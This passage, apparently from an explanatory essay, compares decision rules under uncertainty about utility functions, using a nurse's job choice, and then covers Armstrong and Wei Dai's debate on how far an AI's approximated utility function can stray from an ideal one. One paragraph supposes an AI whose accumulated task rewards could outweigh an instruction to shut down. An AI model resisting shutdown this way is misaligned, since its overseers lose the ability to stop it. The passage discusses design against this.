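| Billing office | −20 | 0 | No | No | 30 |

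No other post beats the mixed one on both functions, so the first rule keeps it. But a gamble with a 45% chance of the manager's post and a 55% chance of the nurse's would beat it, with expected utilities of 6.7 and 4.4. If Ruth could choose by drawing lots, the first rule would exclude the mixed post too.

Neither rule needs a common unit, because each compares an option's score only with other scores on the same function. For the same reason, both rules may permit too many options. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, one option scores 9.47 and 3.05 on two functions and another scores 9.10 and 8.88. The second option scores 0.37 lower on the first function but 5.83 higher on the other. Most people would choose the second option if the units were at all similar, but both rules permit either one.

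A series of permitted choices can also leave Ruth worse off on both functions than when she started. She could swap the manager's post for the nurse's, since neither beats the other, and then swap the nurse's post for a manager's post on a worse ward, which scores 9 and −1. She can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse on every function than one she has already given up, but she then has to remember her earlier choices.

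The first rule becomes very cautious when combined with a default. In one version of Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person keeps the current arrangement unless a proposal is better on every function. Ruth would then stay in whichever job she already had, nurse or manager. A donor who is clueless about long-run effects would likewise keep giving to whichever charity they already supported.

Some researchers think people choose in two stages, first discarding the clearly worse options and then using a second criterion to pick from the rest. Ruth could do this by ranking her functions and using the lower-ranked one only to break ties in the higher. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this *lexicographic* ordering for an instruction to shut down an AI system, because enough completed tasks could outweigh any finite bonus for obeying. They also warn that a rule against killing that took priority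 over everything else could forbid driving to fetch a coffee, since any drive might kill someone.

### Minimising the largest regret

*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, usually produces a single choice. An option's regret on a utility function is how far it falls short of the best option. Ruth finds the largest regret for each post and picks the post where it is smallest. The manager's post has regrets of 0 and 8, the nurse's 6 and 0, and the mixed post 4 and 4, so she should take the mixed post. Averaging utility across the functions would rank that post last, at 5.2.

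Critics usually object that minimax regret is too cautious because it ignores how likely each function is. If *u*₁ were 99% likely, the manager's post would average 9.9 and the mixed post only 5.98, but minimax regret would still favour the mixed post. One far-fetched function can determine the decision if its numbers are large enough, so Ruth has to decide which functions belong in the set.

The rule also needs a common unit, since it compares a regret on one function with a regret on another. It is also sensitive to irrelevant options. With only the two original posts, Ruth should stay a nurse, because her largest regret is 6 as a nurse and 8 as a manager. If the hospital adds a director's post that scores 14 on *u*₁ and −10 on *u*₂, the nurse's largest regret rises to 10 and the manager's stays at 8. Ruth should now become a manager, even though she wouldn't consider the director's post,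 which has a regret of 18.

Minimax regret is more attractive as a way to decide which questions to ask. In 2006 Boutilier and colleagues described ways to choose questions that reduce the largest possible regret. With this approach, the adviser in the earlier example needs only the range of Ruth's possible utilities for the hospital, 0.4 to 0.9, not a distribution. Ruth could lose up to 0.2 in utility if the adviser recommends the hospital, and up to 0.3 if the adviser recommends the firm. If she says that her utility for the hospital is above 0.5, the largest possible loss from recommending it falls to 0.1. If she says it is below 0.5, the firm is better whatever the exact number. The adviser can stop asking questions when the largest possible loss is too small to matter, and this limit on the loss is guaranteed as long as the range and her answers are right.

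### How close an approximation has to be

Armstrong expects any utility function that an AI system could compute to differ greatly from the ideal one his method defines. But he argues that a world chosen with the approximation could still rank highly on the ideal function, and that the approximation would rule out most terrible outcomes.

The claim is coherent because the average size of the errors doesn't determine what an agent chooses. Consider three outcomes and two approximations.

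| Outcome | Ideal function | Rough approximation | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contented life | 10 | −30 | 10 |
| An adequate life | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Painless solitude | −30 | −10 | 11 |

The rough approximation is off by 21 on average and the closer one by about 14. An agent that maximises the rough one picks the adequate life and loses 2, but one that maximises the closer one picks solitude and loses 40, because the closer approximation is wrong only about the worst outcome.

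Armstrong expects the harmless kind of error because people can easily see that total loneliness conflicts with most of their preferences. If they can see it, he argues, a very intelligent AI system could too. Wei Dai objected that Armstrong seemed to be describing a procedure that constructs the utility function and a separate AI system that receives it. In that case the system's intelligence would be no protection, because it would maximise whatever function the procedure produced.

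Armstrong replied that he had meant a system that aims at the ideal function and uses its own intelligence to approximate it. Dai accepted that the argument then works if the ideal is a good definition of human preferences. He then asked how anyone could tell a system to aim at the ideal, and how we could be confident that the ideal captures what we care about. Armstrong pointed to other parts of his proposal and said that both questions need more research.

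The claim assumes that the ideal function gives enough weight to preferences such as "don't kill everyone", and that the agent treats its scores as provisional and keeps checking them against that ideal. An agent that took the closer approximation in the table as final would have no reason to doubt its score of 11 for solitude. Shrinking uncertain estimates or quantilising could make the agent less likely to choose an outcome it overrates, but neither method would identify which outcomes are terrible.

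Armstrong's argument also covers only failures that people would recognise, and he advises caution with such arguments. Dai's example of conscious experience shows why. Suppose an agent fills the future with systems that behave like happy people. If they have no experiences, someone who values positive experiences has lost nearly everything, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether such systems have experiences. Dai suggested that people extend their values to such cases by doing philosophy, and that we might teach an AI system to do the same if we understood how people do it. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether we need that understanding before we can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.
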